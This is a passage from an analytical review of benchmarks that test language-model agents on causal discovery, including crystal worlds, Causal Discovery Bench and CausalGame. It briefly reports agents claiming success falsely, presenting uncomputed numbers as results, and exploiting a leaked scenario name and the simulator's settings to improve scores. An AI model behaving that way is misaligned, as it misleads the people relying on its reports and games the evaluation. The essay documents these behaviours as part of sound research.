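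A fitted equation can predict perfectly even if it has the wrong direct causes. If every crystal had a base temperature of 30, temperature would always equal 30 + 2 × radiation, and the equation "frequency = 80 + 5 × radiation" would fit every record and correctly predict the reactor crystal's frequency. It would fail only if somebody changed the temperature without changing the radiation.

CausaLab could test for this by asking agents to predict the frequency after an intervention, using only readings from before it. Even correct answers would not be conclusive. In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) cites a theoretical result by Richens and Everitt that connects reliable prediction under a wide range of interventions with having a causal model. But Murphy cautions that a finite set of prediction tests can't establish that the causes are right. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*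 (2025), for example, a model accurately predicted the orbits of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. When the researchers had it predict forces, the results implied a nonsensical law instead of Newton's.

Interventions helped GPT-5.2-high find the missing arrows. When it started from five records, its edge F1 rose from 0.47 without interventions to 0.79 with a budget of five interventions, one for each property. A budget of 20 raised it very little further. Its predictions were less accurate with interventions than with records alone (80% versus 92%), but that is a difference of only six worlds out of 50. Yang and colleagues ran each world once, so the difference could be chance.

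The runs without any records are harder to interpret. In worlds with four variables, GPT-5.2-high predicted 98–100% of the frequencies correctly from interventions alone, yet its written hypotheses scored only 0.24–0.33 for the arrows into the frequency. An agent with such a poor equation should not have predicted so well, so it had probably worked out more than it wrote down. If so, the low graph scores for these runs partly reflect its failure to write down what it had found.

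### Harder equations, hidden disturbances and larger graphs

An agent can also find most of the graph and still predict badly. Yang and colleagues kept the same 50 four-variable graphs but made the equations quadratic, so that each cause p contributed a term in p² as well as one in p. The accuracy of GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, fell from 48% to 24%. It identified which properties mattered almost as well as before (its edge F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.74), but it was much worse at estimating how much they mattered (its score for the weights in the frequency equation fell from 0.59 to 0.25).

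In another set of worlds, a hidden disturbance took a new random value after every intervention and shifted some of the properties. When the disturbance did not enter the frequency's equation, GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed between 40% and 54%, but its edge F1 fell to between 0.61 and 0.70 in the settings that Yang and colleagues discuss. When the disturbance could shift the frequency directly, accuracy fell to between 26% and 40%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that some earlier successes came from fitting a single equation, without finding a mechanism that holds up under disturbance. This is weak evidence, because noise in the frequency makes its equation harder to estimate even for an agent that knows the whole graph.

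When Yang and colleagues let the frequency affect other properties in four-variable worlds, GPT-5-mini's prediction accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but its edge F1, which measures how well it recovered the causal graph, fell from 0.79 to 0.61. Accuracy probably rose because fewer arrows now led into the frequency.

Both scores fell as the graphs grew. Each cell below gives the share of correct predictions, then edge F1, for agents with two records and the full intervention budget.

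| Variables | GPT-5.2-high | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100%, 1.00 | 90%, 0.89 | 96%, 0.80 |
| 4 | 94%, 0.96 | 48%, 0.79 | 52%, 0.60 |
| 5 | 92%, 0.91 | 18%, 0.70 | 36%, 0.58 |
| 6 | 80%, 0.84 | 24%, 0.63 | 34%, 0.48 |
| 7 | 64%, 0.75 | 16%, 0.52 | 36%, 0.39 |

With seven variables, GPT-5-mini recovered more of the graph than Qwen3.5 did but made correct predictions less than half as often. GPT-5.2-high did best on both measures, but its seven-variable graphs still had an average structural Hamming distance of 4.8 from the true graphs, in worlds with about ten arrows. Qwen3.5 without thinking averaged 10.8, slightly worse than submitting an empty graph.

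Some of GPT-5-mini's errors seem to come from trouble with algebra. In six-variable worlds without interventions, it predicted 30% of frequencies correctly when given five records but only 14% when given 20. The frequency equation in these worlds has at most six unknown numbers, so 20 noise-free records should be more than enough to solve it. The instruction to derive the equation by causal reasoning rather than by fitting curves to the data may have contributed.

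### Experiments that someone else chose

Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of interventions, which they call "Golden", instead of letting it experiment. The interventions were selected to leave few possible graphs.

| Variables | Interventions | Correct predictions | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agent's own | 48% | 0.79 |
| 4 | Supplied | 90% | 0.73 |
| 6 | Agent's own | 24% | 0.63 |
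| 6 | Supplied | 44% | 0.57 |

The supplied records greatly improved the predictions, but the graphs got slightly worse. Yang and colleagues conclude that good intervention data can't replace the agent's own choice of experiments. The project page makes a stronger claim, that the discovery is "in the choosing, not just the data".

The comparison can't establish this, because the two groups of agents saw different data. The supplied series might have made the frequency equation easy to fit but the other arrows harder for GPT-5-mini to infer. An agent that receives finished records also has fewer chances to revise its hypothesis than one that must write a new version after every test. The fall in edge F1 is only about 0.06, based on one run per world, with no margin of error given.

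A fairer test gives one agent exactly the records that another agent collected. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with GPT-4o, following a design from Markant and Gureckis's studies of human learning. The model had to work out three kinds of hidden system: short programs that process lists of numbers, rules that generate strings of letters, and an equation for how a person values goods. It began with ten random examples. In the active condition it could then submit its own queries, and in the "yoked" condition it was given the results of those queries instead. It did worse in the yoked condition on all three.

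Geng and colleagues also passed GPT-4o's queries to another model, Llama-3.3-70B. These queries helped Llama little or not at all compared with random examples, and it always did better with its own. So there is direct evidence that language models can gain something from running their own tests, but the gain may not come from choosing the tests. In the active condition, GPT-4o also stopped every five queries to analyse the data and state a hypothesis, which the yoked condition left out. Adding these pauses to active runs raised GPT-4o's scores from 43 to 51 on the programs, from 24 to 35 on the strings and from 35 to 38 on the equation.

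Researchers could isolate the effect of choosing experiments in CausaLab by replaying an agent's experiments to a second copy of the same model, one result at a time, and asking for a hypothesis after each. If the second copy drew equally good graphs, choosing the experiments would not matter. For now, the jump from 48% to 90% is the clearer finding. GPT-5-mini could make good predictions from well-chosen experiments but often failed to run such experiments itself, which fits Liu and Peng's view that agents have more trouble designing experiments than interpreting evidence.

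### Stopping with a theory that doesn't fit

Yang and colleagues attribute many failures to agents that commit too soon. In worlds with four and five variables, GPT-5-mini left about half of its intervention budget unspent. But it did so in both successful and failed runs, so the number of tests can't explain why some runs failed. In a four-variable world, half the budget is six interventions, twice as many as well-chosen shifts would require. A larger budget didn't help much. With three initial records and limits of 3, 6, 12 and 24 interventions, the model's accuracy was 62%, 64%, 66% and 58%, and its edge F1 stayed at about 0.72 or 0.73.

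The final hypotheses are better evidence that agents stopped too early. According to the project page, hypotheses in successful runs matched the agent's own data 90.8% of the time, and those in failed runs only 45.6%. Some difference was inevitable because the same frequency equation governs all the crystals, so an equation that is right about the reactor crystal will usually fit the earlier records too. But agents in failed runs often already had the evidence against their hypotheses. They could have found the mistake without running another experiment, by putting the recorded properties into their equation and comparing the result with the recorded frequency.

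Yang and colleagues added one such check before the final answer, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable worlds rose from 48% to 60%. The gain is six worlds out of 50, which could be due to chance, and they report no repeat runs. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check on a Gemini model. Removing it from a version of their system without explicit belief updating lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 54.6% at finding altered laws of physics and from 67.9% to 64.2% at finding the rate law of an enzyme reaction. Accuracy was higher with the check in both tasks, but by less than in Yang and colleagues' test.

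This kind of check can detect equations that contradict the data, but if the hypothesis gives an equation only for the frequency, as CausaLab's format requires, it can't detect a missing or reversed arrow between two other properties. All three hypotheses in the radiation example would pass, so checking only the frequency could improve predictions without improving the graph. To detect the wrong link, the agent would also have to state an equation for temperature and compare it with what happened when it changed the radiation.

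The agent must also act on what it finds. Yu and colleagues analysed 243 runs of a standard agent on the physics task. In 15.7% of them, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports the same behaviour in the analysis of biological data. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, Claude agents noticed that it was gone, but they kept their original answers often enough to retain 77% of the credit. In the less artificial work of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents also settled on an approach too quickly in pilot runs. The researchers then required a minimum period of early exploration, but the agents still committed to unpromising approaches too soon.

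## Is the weak point choosing experiments or interpreting them?

An agent that ends with a wrong theory may have run poor experiments or misread good ones. Better records improved models' answers in the blicket game and GPT-5-mini's predictions in the crystal laboratory, but mistakes remained in both, so agents seem to have some trouble with each step. Causal Discovery Bench, which Liu and Peng built with Ming Shen and Zijun Gao, is a detailed attempt to measure how much each step contributes. Much of the benchmark concerns a mistake that is easy to make when one cause works through another.

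### Direct and total effects

Suppose X₁ affects X₂, and X₂ affects the outcome Y:

- X₂ := 2X₁ + noise
- Y := 3X₂ + noise

If an experimenter raises X₁ by one unit and lets X₂ vary, X₂ rises by 2 and Y rises by 2 × 3 = 6, which is the total effect of X₁ on Y. If the experimenter also holds X₂ fixed, Y doesn't move, so the direct effect is 0. An agent that never holds X₂ fixed will see Y respond strongly and wrongly name X₁ as a direct cause.

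In a linear system, multiplying the coefficients along each path from X₁ to Y and adding up the paths gives the total effect. If X₁ also had its own arrow to Y, the two kinds of experiment would give these results:

| Coefficient on the arrow X₁ → Y | Change in Y with X₂ free | Change in Y with X₂ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no arrow) | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| −6 | 0 | −6 |

In the last row, an agent that left X₂ free would miss a strong direct cause. Exact cancellation like this essentially never happens in Causal Discovery Bench, because the program draws the coefficients from a continuous range.

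A controlled experiment avoids both mistakes. The experimenter only has to fix the variables on a path from X₁ to Y, but an agent that doesn't know the graph can't tell which those are, so it is safest to fix every other candidate. This also removes the variation that the other causes would add to Y, so the experiment can be smaller.

If the agent can see all the relevant variables, it can also find direct effects by fitting one equation for Y, with every candidate included, to plain observations. With enough data, the fitted coefficients will approach 0 for X₁ and 3 for X₂.

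### Experiments with a price

Each world in Causal Discovery Bench has a population of simulated cases, a list of candidate variables named with random strings, and a noisy outcome Y. The agent must name the direct causes of Y and estimate the size of each effect. It has a fixed budget for collecting data. It can observe a case, which shows the ordinary values of all the variables, or run an experiment, which uses more of the budget per case. For an experiment, the agent chooses one or more variables, two settings for them and a number of cases, and the program divides the cases at random between the two settings. The worlds have no hidden confounders, but the effects differ somewhat from case to case, so small samples can give misleading results.

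Liu and Peng use a standard formula for the number of cases each group needs:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect the experimenter wants to detect, and σ² is the variance that remains in Y when the other candidates are fixed. An experiment of this size will detect an effect of δ at least 80% of the time. Halving δ quadruples the number of cases needed. The median requirement in these worlds is only 6.6 cases.

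The reference cost of a world covers a round of observations to screen the candidate causes, plus one sufficiently large controlled experiment on each candidate that remains. The default budget is five times the reference cost. To check that this budget was enough, Liu and Peng ran a simple statistical procedure that screens the candidates, runs one controlled experiment on each and applies a standard test to the results. The procedure found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials on the default budget, but in only 60 of 300 when the budget equaled the reference cost. An agent with a sound plan can therefore succeed on the default budget.

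### Supplying the evidence

Thirteen models from five companies ran 3,802 episodes. In one set of tests, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the evidence instead of having it design its own experiments. For each candidate cause, Sonnet received a set of observations and an experiment. In one version of each world, the experiments held the other candidates fixed. In the other version, the other candidates could vary, so the experiments measured total effects. Sonnet found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds with the controlled experiments and in 9 of 15 with the uncontrolled ones. For the causes it named correctly, the average error in its effect estimates rose from 0.11 to 0.32 when it had to design its own experiments.

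The 14 correct answers are good evidence that Sonnet can interpret a clean comparison when given one for every candidate. The drop to 9 is harder to classify, and with so few worlds it could be chance. If it is real, it is at least partly a failure of interpretation, because Sonnet treated accurate results from uncontrolled experiments as proof of a direct cause. It could have avoided this mistake by estimating the direct effects from the observations or by running more experiments, which the rules allowed.

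In another test, Liu and Peng showed Sonnet the true graph and asked only for the sizes of the effects. Sonnet did no controlled experiments in any of 15 runs. Liu and Peng take this as a sign of a fundamental limitation, but an agent that already knows the graph can estimate the effects from observations, which use fewer resources, so avoiding controlled experiments is not necessarily a mistake.

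### Where the 94.5% comes from

For the full task, a program checks what evidence an agent had collected about each candidate the agent got wrong. The agent may never have tested the candidate, or may have tested it without controlling the others or on too few cases. The evidence may still have been inconclusive when the agent submitted its answer, or it may have been clear and the agent misread it. Across 3,779 scored episodes, Liu and Peng attribute 94.5% of the errors to poor experimental design and 5.5% to inference.

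The program attributes each error to the earliest step that went wrong, which can hide weaknesses in later steps. For example, an agent with 100 candidates to judge might test 10 properly and misread five of the results, then guess about the other 90 and get 45 wrong. The program would attribute 45 of the 50 errors, or 90%, to design, even though the agent misread half the results of its proper tests.

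Liu and Peng recognise this problem. They arrange the skills in four levels:

1. designing one experiment that isolates a direct effect
2. covering every candidate
3. making each test large enough
4. resolving evidence that conflicts

They advise reading an agent's results from the lowest level up, because a level is informative only if the agent has passed the ones below it. By that rule, we can learn little from a small share of errors at the fourth level when agents mostly fail at the first or second. A fairer measure of inference would be how often agents are wrong about candidates they have tested properly.

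Sonnet did worse on another of their measures, which is close to this one. In random graphs, its recall among the candidates it had resolved was 0.48 with six variables and 0.44 with eighteen. Sonnet apparently missed about half of the direct causes for which it had usable evidence. That is hard to reconcile with 14 correct answers out of 15, unless evidence is much harder to use when it builds up over many turns than when it is organized and presented all at once.

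The program also counts only experiments as tests. If an agent fits an equation to observations and gets it wrong, the program records that the agent never tested the candidate, even though the mistake was in the analysis. When an agent takes a total effect for a direct one, the program attributes the error to the missing control, although the agent also misunderstood its result. So the 94.5% is better read as the share of errors made without adequate experimental evidence, not the share that would disappear if somebody else designed the experiments.

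The shape of the graph changes which errors appear. Uncontrolled tests accounted for only 1% of errors in 1,738 episodes where no candidate acted through another, but 44% in 1,104 episodes where some did. The share from untested candidates fell from 69% to 42%. Without intermediate variables, the total effect equals the direct effect, so an uncontrolled test still gives the right answer. The 1% is therefore not evidence that agents used better controls in the first group.

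Agents left more candidates unresolved in larger graphs. Sonnet left an average of 4.6 unresolved in graphs with six variables and 8.5 in graphs with eighteen.

### Larger budgets, smaller purchases and a written procedure

When Liu and Peng multiplied an agent's budget by 125, its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 17% to 78%. But it ran no controlled experiments at any budget below the largest, and even at the largest it ran one in only 15% of episodes. This suggests that budget was not the main obstacle to better experiments.

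| | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 17% | 78% |
| Errors from untested candidates | 90% | 0% |
| Errors from uncontrolled tests | 6% | 81% |

The last column of error shares is based on only 16 errors, but the change is what we would expect if early faults hide later ones. Once the agent had a large enough budget to test every candidate, its failure to control the others became visible. The low starting score may also exaggerate the agent's weakness. If the smallest budget was close to the reference cost, even the statistical procedure would have succeeded only about a fifth of the time.

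Limiting how much the agent could buy at once changed its behaviour more, raising the rate of correct answers from 21% to 64% and the share of episodes with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. The best limit was 7 cases per purchase, close to the 6.58 that the sample-size formula required. With a tight limit, three different prompts gave indistinguishable results. Liu and Peng think the limit helps because it sets a sensible sample size, which the agent doesn't work out for itself. The limit may also leave the agent with enough money to return to a candidate after a first, uncontrolled test.

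Models differ widely in whether they run controlled experiments without help. When six models were tested on the same 15 worlds, two ran about ten controlled experiments per episode and the other four ran at most one. Price and size did not reliably predict success. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a line of faster and cheaper models, found the exact causes in 93% of these worlds. On harder worlds it scored 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 36%, though the two models were given different worlds. The two weakest of the six resolved only 2% and 5% of the candidates, yet gave exactly correct answers 13% and 33% of the time.

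Liu and Peng also wrote a five-step procedure into the prompt for three models that had never run a controlled experiment. The models then averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 controlled experiments per episode and answered correctly 87%, 73% and 40% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which runs controlled experiments unprompted, scored 100%. The researchers conclude that a prompt can produce the behaviour but not the capability.

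That conclusion looks too strong given the paper's own figures. Two other models also run controlled experiments unprompted, but they succeeded in only 60% and 53% of worlds, less than the best two models with the procedure. Since these two already have the habit that most agents lack, their errors must come from gaps in coverage, small samples or inference. A breakdown of those errors would be more useful for locating the weak point than the overall 94.5%.

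### Giving the same data to a different reader

Liu and Peng varied who supplied the evidence, but a language model always interpreted it. Geng and colleagues varied the interpreter as well. They gave the same data to GPT-4o and to a Bayesian program in tests with hidden list programs, string rules and an equation for how a person values goods. The Bayesian program starts with a probability for each possible rule, usually favouring simple ones, and updates the probabilities after each example.

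| Interpreter | With random examples | With GPT-4o's queries added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stops improving after about 10 | Keeps improving |
| Bayesian program | Keeps improving up to 100 | Not generally better than with random examples |

GPT-4o's queries were therefore not especially informative in themselves. Random examples contained plenty of information that the Bayesian program could use but GPT-4o could not. Part of GPT-4o's gain from making its own queries may have come from pausing to analyse the data.

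For each task, two human experts examined 20 of GPT-4o's worst failures from runs with random examples. In the list task, 17 of the 20 failures came from GPT-4o proposing rules that were too complicated. One hidden program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o proposed that the program sorted the list and returned the third smallest. The first example was the list 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 with the answer 5, whereas the third smallest number is 51. GPT-4o could therefore have rejected its rule without another experiment. In the equation task, 16 of the 20 failures came from overlooking the data. In one of them, the model described how to estimate the weights and then gave plausible-looking numbers without doing the calculation.

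These results suggest that interpretation is the weak point, whereas Liu and Peng's suggest that it is design. The tasks are difficult in different ways. In Geng and colleagues' tasks, almost any example gives useful information about the rule, and there is no noise, but the agent has to invent a program or a grammar that fits. In Causal Discovery Bench, the possible answers are just lists of variables, and after a controlled experiment the agent only has to compare two averages. The hard part is getting a meaningful comparison, because an uncontrolled experiment measures the total effect no matter how many times the agent repeats it.

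The Bayesian program also had an unfair advantage, since its designers had built it for these tasks and its hypotheses always included the true rule. But in a fourth task, a board game with unknown winning conditions, GPT-4o did no better with its own queries than with observations. Geng and colleagues suspect that building a board, choosing a move and predicting the result was too much to do at once.

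*Model Discovery Agent* reports a similar weakness in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which had to predict how simulated neurons and diabetic patients would respond to new interventions. Luna predicted less accurately than a system that fitted explicit equations to the data, whether it used experiments it had chosen or ones chosen by a Bayesian program, so better experiments did not eliminate the difference. However, Luna had to predict directly from data in its prompt, while the other system used numerical fitting and simulation, so much of the difference may come from calculation.

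### When the agent already has an opinion

Causal Discovery Bench gives variables meaningless names, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge instead of the data, as it often could in real science. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* tests for this by supplying data on gene activity in single cells, which the agent only has to analyse and interpret. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. The researchers then edited the data files in two ways, either removing the evidence for each answer or making it support a different answer. When they gave credit only for correct answers that also responded to both changes, the score fell to 41%.

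On ten questions about genes, the agents followed reversed evidence 58% of the time. When the researchers hid the gene names, this rose to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data but often gave more weight to what they already believed. This can be reasonable, since a biologist whose data contradicted a well-established fact might also suspect an error in the file. But such an agent will have trouble discovering that an accepted view is wrong, even after a perfectly designed experiment.

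*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* provides the broadest evidence that interpretation is a problem. It covers more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on simulated research tasks. In tasks where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying ions in a solution or working out a hidden circuit, the agent ignored a result it had collected in 60% of runs. But it also left a hypothesis untested in 63% of runs, so poor experimenting was about as common as poor interpretation. Across all the tasks, only 26% of runs included an agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it.

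A language model applied these labels, and a run counts even if the agent ignored only one unimportant result, so the percentages are not error rates. The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. In the hypothesis-testing tasks, performance improved only when agents received almost the whole run. The opening steps should have helped if agents mainly struggled to start an investigation, but not if the decisive experiments usually come late.

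### Evidence that reaches the model but not its answer

A model may also extract the right information from a result and then fail to use it. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They gave the model a record of controlled interventions and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether an action directly changed a particular variable. They trained the probe on 12 families of worlds and tested it on six others.

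The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of two accuracies: one on questions whose answer is yes and one on questions whose answer is no. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Source of the answer | Original mechanisms | After renaming | After changing the delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own yes or no | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Probe on the model's last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
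| Classifier that saw only the question | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |

The probe was right far more often than the model, so the model's internal state contained information about the mechanism that it did not use in its answers. But some of the probe's success may come from patterns in the questions, because a classifier given none of the evidence also beat the model. The probe was also trained on 504 questions with their correct answers, so it may have done some of the interpreting itself. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the effects came after a different delay, so it was not detecting a general understanding of the mechanism.

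In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the same model choose its own interventions for 100 steps. With a prompt about causal reasoning, its edge F1 was 0.163, and it recorded about 82 false links per run. They then added a program that recorded a link only if the effect followed the action clearly more often than it followed a reference action and the link passed several other checks. Edge F1 rose to between 0.678 and 0.727, depending on the version, and false links fell to six or fewer.

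Zhang and colleagues credit this gain to the stricter treatment of evidence, which would make interpretation the weak point. The runs don't show that Qwen identified the right links and then failed to use them, because nobody probed its internal state. They also don't show that Qwen chose good experiments. Two planning programs that used no language model scored 0.680 and 0.697, about the same as Qwen with the added checks.

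## What happens when the evidence itself is misleading?

Most of the worlds described so far gave agents records that were sometimes sparse or noisy but not misleading, so a larger sample would have brought the agent closer to the truth. Real records are often worse, because they may be affected by selection bias, measurement error, or a confounder like the hidden switch behind the two lights. Selection bias arises when the outcome of a case affects whether it enters the record. Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true one.

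### Bombers that did not return

Suppose 100 bombers each take one hit in the engine and another 100 each take one in the fuselage. If engine hits bring down 60% of the planes they strike and fuselage hits bring down 10%, 40 planes return with engine damage and 90 with fuselage damage. Someone who inspects only the returning planes might armour the fuselage, although engine hits are six times as deadly.

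In a popular story, the statistician Abraham Wald explained this to American officers during the Second World War and told them to armour the engines. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds little evidence for the scene, since Wald's memoranda on the subject contain no such advice. But Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald worked out how to estimate which parts were really vulnerable.

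The memoranda, reprinted as Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), show how to correct for the missing planes. In one example, 400 planes set out and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Wald assumes that only enemy fire brings planes down and, in this example, that every hit is equally dangerous. If a plane survives each hit with probability q, the 20 planes that returned with two hits stand for 20/q² planes that would have taken two hits if none had been fatal. Since 80 planes were hit in all,

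32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing down the plane. Wald could calculate this because he knew how many planes were missing.

Random measurement errors in an outcome average out over many trials, but random errors in the recorded cause make its effect look too small, however large the sample. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, the apparent effect is half the real one. Nutrition researchers have this problem because people misreport what they eat. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the cause directly.

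### A drone with seven parts

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds these problems into a game. The agent designs drones to survive a flight through a hostile canyon by choosing how much armour to put on the engine, wings, body, cockpit, antenna, camera and gun. In most scenarios it starts with an archive of earlier flights that leaves out lost drones. It can then fly up to 200 test drones in at most ten batches. After each batch it learns how many survived, but it sees damage only on the survivors. Finally, it commits to one design, which the game scores on 1,000 drones, and writes an explanation. The survival rate needed to win is 75% in 13 of the 14 scenarios and 55% in the other.

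An archive of survivors shows 100% survival for any design that ever came back, so the archive in the antenna scenario would suggest that antenna armour protects the drone even if it didn't. One archive, for example, shows drones with antenna armour of 20 or 25, all of which survived.

In the hidden model, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Storms occur on 80% of flights and can destroy the antenna, which makes the drone much harder to detect. The antenna starts with 50 health points. If a storm would do damage d, armour of x prevents the smaller of 3.5x and 0.8d. The chance of detection is then

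- b + 0.75 × (health left ÷ 50) if the antenna still works
- 0.3b if it is dead

where b is the base risk. With d = 50 and, for illustration, b = 10%, the model gives:

| Antenna armour | Antenna health left | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 5 | 17.5 | 36% |
| 10 | 35 | 63% |
| 20 | 40 | 70% |
| 40 | 40 | 70% |

The published solution is to put no armour on the antenna, which gives a survival rate of about 82%. An agent that tests only armour values of 20 and above will see only chance variation in survival.

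Chen and colleagues' project page replays two real sessions. One agent began with a control, flying the archive's default design again. If the archive was a fair record, nearly every drone should have survived, but only 40% did. The agent then removed the antenna armour, and 85% survived. Of its final 1,000 drones, 926 survived. The other agent, in a variant of the scenario, never tested antenna armour below 20. Its best batch had armour of 40 and a survival rate of 60%. It used that armour for its final 1,000 drones, and 344 survived.

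The control could have shown that the archive was misleading with only five test drones, because a design with a true survival rate of 90% would lose three or more drones out of five less than 1% of the time. The control doesn't reveal why drones are lost, though, and an agent can win without it. In another session, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B raised the antenna armour to 20, and 6 of 10 drones survived. After this unexpected result, it tried zero armour on the antenna, and 17 of 20 survived. It saved 825 drones in the final.

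### Altitude and weather

CausalGame's *Documentation* explains that the altitude scenario copies a historical mistake. The nineteenth-century statistician William Farr thought that living at a higher altitude protected people from cholera, when the cause was contaminated water in low-lying areas. In the game, the mission zone determines both a drone's altitude, which the agent can see, and the level of electromagnetic interference, which it can't. The interference makes drones fail, but drones that fly low are lost more often, which tempts the agent to improve the engine. The solution is to armour an additional part, a shield, and to choose a signal filter from five optional modules. Together they block 92.5% of the interference, and about 80% of drones survive.

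One other scenario adds measurement error, with 20% noise in rain and 5% in clear weather. It also changes the weather between the tests and the final flight, so we can't tell from a low score how well agents handle measurement error alone.

### How the models did

Chen and colleagues ran 30 models three times in each scenario. When agents worked step by step, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, 68.0%, compared with calculated optima of 78% to 85%. The differences among the leading models could easily be due to chance. Submitting the initial design unchanged gave an average of 49.0%, random armour 52.0%, and maximum armour on every part 52.7%. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, averaged 49.5%, about the same as these rules.

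Across the 30 models, working step by step raised scores by less than one point on average compared with the alternative mode, in which the model answers a single prompt with a program that can fly test batches and submit a design. Individual models varied more. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting gained 9.4 points from working step by step, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 10.3. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest single-prompt average, at 68.6%. The two modes also differ in their tools and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking between experiments. A coding-agent program that could keep files and write its own analyses raised the average of five models from 60.5% to 67.4%.

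Scores in the game correlated only weakly with scores on other benchmarks. Apart from one test of factual knowledge, every correlation was below 0.35. Chen and colleagues conclude that the game measures something other than general ability. Measurement error also weakens correlations, but it probably can't explain this result. Scores in the game's two modes correlate at 0.65, and if that is a rough measure of reliability, removing the noise from the game's scores would raise a correlation of 0.35 only to about 0.43.

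### Who grades the explanations?

Three language models grade each session using a description of the true mechanism. Eleven of the 16 points are for causal reasoning: five for naming the mechanism, four for identifying the false lead, and two for giving a detailed chain of causes with testable predictions. On each of these three criteria, 5% to 7% of sessions received full credit, and 87% to 92% received none.

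Good survival didn't guarantee a good explanation, much as correct predictions didn't guarantee a correct graph in the crystal laboratory. Antenna sessions in the top tier for survival averaged 0.42 out of 1 for naming the mechanism. Only two altitude sessions reached the top tier, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. Agents' claims of success were also unreliable. In 39 sessions, the agent claimed success with a design that fell clearly short of the threshold.

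The grades also have weaknesses. The judges agreed only moderately on the causal criteria, and Chen and colleagues compared them with one another but not with people. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du et al., 2026), a benchmark of statistical pitfalls, did compare its model judge with human experts. In one of the three gradings that Chen and colleagues print, the judge gave zero for both the mechanism and the false lead, explaining that it had not been given the description of the true mechanism. If this happened often, the share of zeros is too high. The printed task instructions also set only a survival target, so an agent that understood the mechanism may not have known that it should explain it in full.

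The agents' designs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the judges. In 12.5% of the antenna sessions, the agent reduced the antenna armour, but only to between 6 and 10. In another 9.7%, it tried armour of 5 or less but submitted a design with 10 or more. If the agent had known that a working antenna attracted the enemy, it would have had little reason to do either.

### Could the agents have known?

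The instructions warn that some environmental data are hidden, but not that the archive leaves out lost drones. The agents still had reason to be suspicious, because the task was to reach 75% survival in a hostile canyon, and a complete archive in which every drone survived would mean that someone had already met that target.

In early runs, the software accidentally revealed the scenario's internal name, which included the word "trap". Thirteen models repeated the name in their final reports, in 20% to 62% of trials. Survival in those trials was 18.5 points higher on average than in trials run after Chen and colleagues hid the name. This suggests that agents can find good designs once they know there is something to look for. However, agents that noticed the name may have been investigating more thoroughly anyway, and some coding agents also looked up the simulator's settings. The main results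 come from runs after the researchers fixed the leak, but the printed instructions still have the heading "Antenna Trap Experiment", which would have given agents a hint if they saw it.

### How much of the shortfall is causal?

An average over all 14 scenarios hides large differences between them:

| Scenarios | Published optimum | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna (6) | 82% | 79.0% | 72.0% |
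| Altitude, same conditions throughout (6) | 80% | 69.9% | 63.2% |
| Altitude, conditions change (1) | 80% | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| Weather (1) | 78% | 27.3% | 25.3% |

The two scenarios in which conditions change account for more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's total shortfall. The equations for the weather scenario show how a good experimenter could fail. Strong antenna armour saves almost every drone in a storm but very few in clear weather. Storms occur on 70% of the test flights and only 30% of the final ones, and an agent that wasn't warned of this change had no reason to prepare for it. A design that saves about 70% of drones in the tests may therefore save little more than 30% in the final.

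In the antenna scenarios, the shortfall is probably larger than the table suggests, because it is possible to beat the published optimum. The winning session on the project page saved 92.6% of its drones, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged the same figure over three runs of one antenna variant. With 1,000 drones, chance can't explain a result ten points above the optimum.

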